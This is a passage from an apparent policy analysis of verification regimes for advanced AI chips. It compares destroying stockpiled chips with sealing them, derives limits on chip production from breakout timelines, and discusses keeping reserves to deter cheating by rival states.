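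accumulated compute = 10^21 × p × (t − 3)² / 2

Voronoi's *Ranked* suggests possible values for p. Chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 1.5 million a month. Huawei, the only Chinese company listed, shipped 132,000, or 44,000 a month. The table compares new production with a retained stockpile of a million chips, which would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP at month 4.0.

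| New chips per month | Month new chips reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Month new chips overtake the retained stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 | about 200 |
| 44,000 (Huawei, late 2025) | 7.8 | 47 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 22 |
| 250,000 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 1.5 million (world, late 2025) | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The last row is an extreme case, since no country controls all the world's chip production and few could find enough buildings and power for 1.5 million new chips a month.

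At Huawei's production rate, new chips would take nearly four years to match the total compute of the million stockpiled chips, but they would reach the fixed target only 3.8 months later than the stockpile would. Destroying the stockpile gains more time when production is lower. It delays the target by just 2.2 months if the state makes 100,000 new chips a month, and by nine months if it makes 10,000.

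An agreement that destroyed chips but left the factories running would therefore gain little time. Epoch AI notes that production has grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the world's stock. At the late-2025 production rate, factories could replace the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then in about 13 months. Closing the factories but leaving them intact would add the time needed to restart them to every date in the table. Dismantling them would add much more, perhaps the decade or more that Scher and colleagues expect.

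The same backward calculation gives a limit on production. For a state with no chips in stock, a 12-month window and a target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP allow about 12,300 new chips a month, less than 1% of world output in late 2025. If the state also has a sealed stockpile of N chips, the two must share one allowance:

8N + 40.5p ≤ 500,000

Producing one chip a month uses about as much of the allowance as keeping five sealed chips. For example, a state could keep 31,000 sealed chips and make about 6,200 a month. The Iran deal also controlled both production and stocks. Inspectors were to watch Iran's production and storage of centrifuge rotors for 20 years, twice as long as the limit on operating centrifuges.

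### The case for keeping chips

If an agreement controls production, destroying the chips gains more time, but it also costs more because the owner can't easily replace them. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost more than $600 billion at 2025 H100 prices. If the chips were sealed instead, the owner could still use them after verification improved.

Keeping the chips is also easier to reverse, because governments can destroy a sealed chip later but can't restore a shredded one. They might want to use the chips if they discover that the target is much higher than they had feared, or find a safe way to use more compute. But the owner might refuse to destroy the chips later, particularly if relations had worsened.

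A reserve can also discourage the other side from cheating. In Gan's model, a compliant country deters a breakout by being ready to resume development, which it could not do if it had destroyed its chips and could not replace them. The threat is credible only if the country would rather race than wait. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat is not credible until the countries have done about six months of safety research.

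The reserve is most useful against a rival with hidden chips, but a low limit makes it less effective for that purpose. With base-case delays, a rival with 100,000 hidden chips would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months. A country with only the permitted 62,500 chips would need twelve months, even if it opened its reserve on the same day. A larger reserve would close the gap, but would also let that country break out faster.

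The economic case for storing chips weakens over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations make them outdated within years or even months. An old chip may be worth little to a company, but better algorithms let it do more in a breakout. Governments could therefore seal the chips at first and destroy them in stages as their commercial value fell. The early stages would matter most, because if algorithms improve threefold a year, the 12-month limit falls by more than 40,000 chips in the first year and by only about 14,000 in the second.
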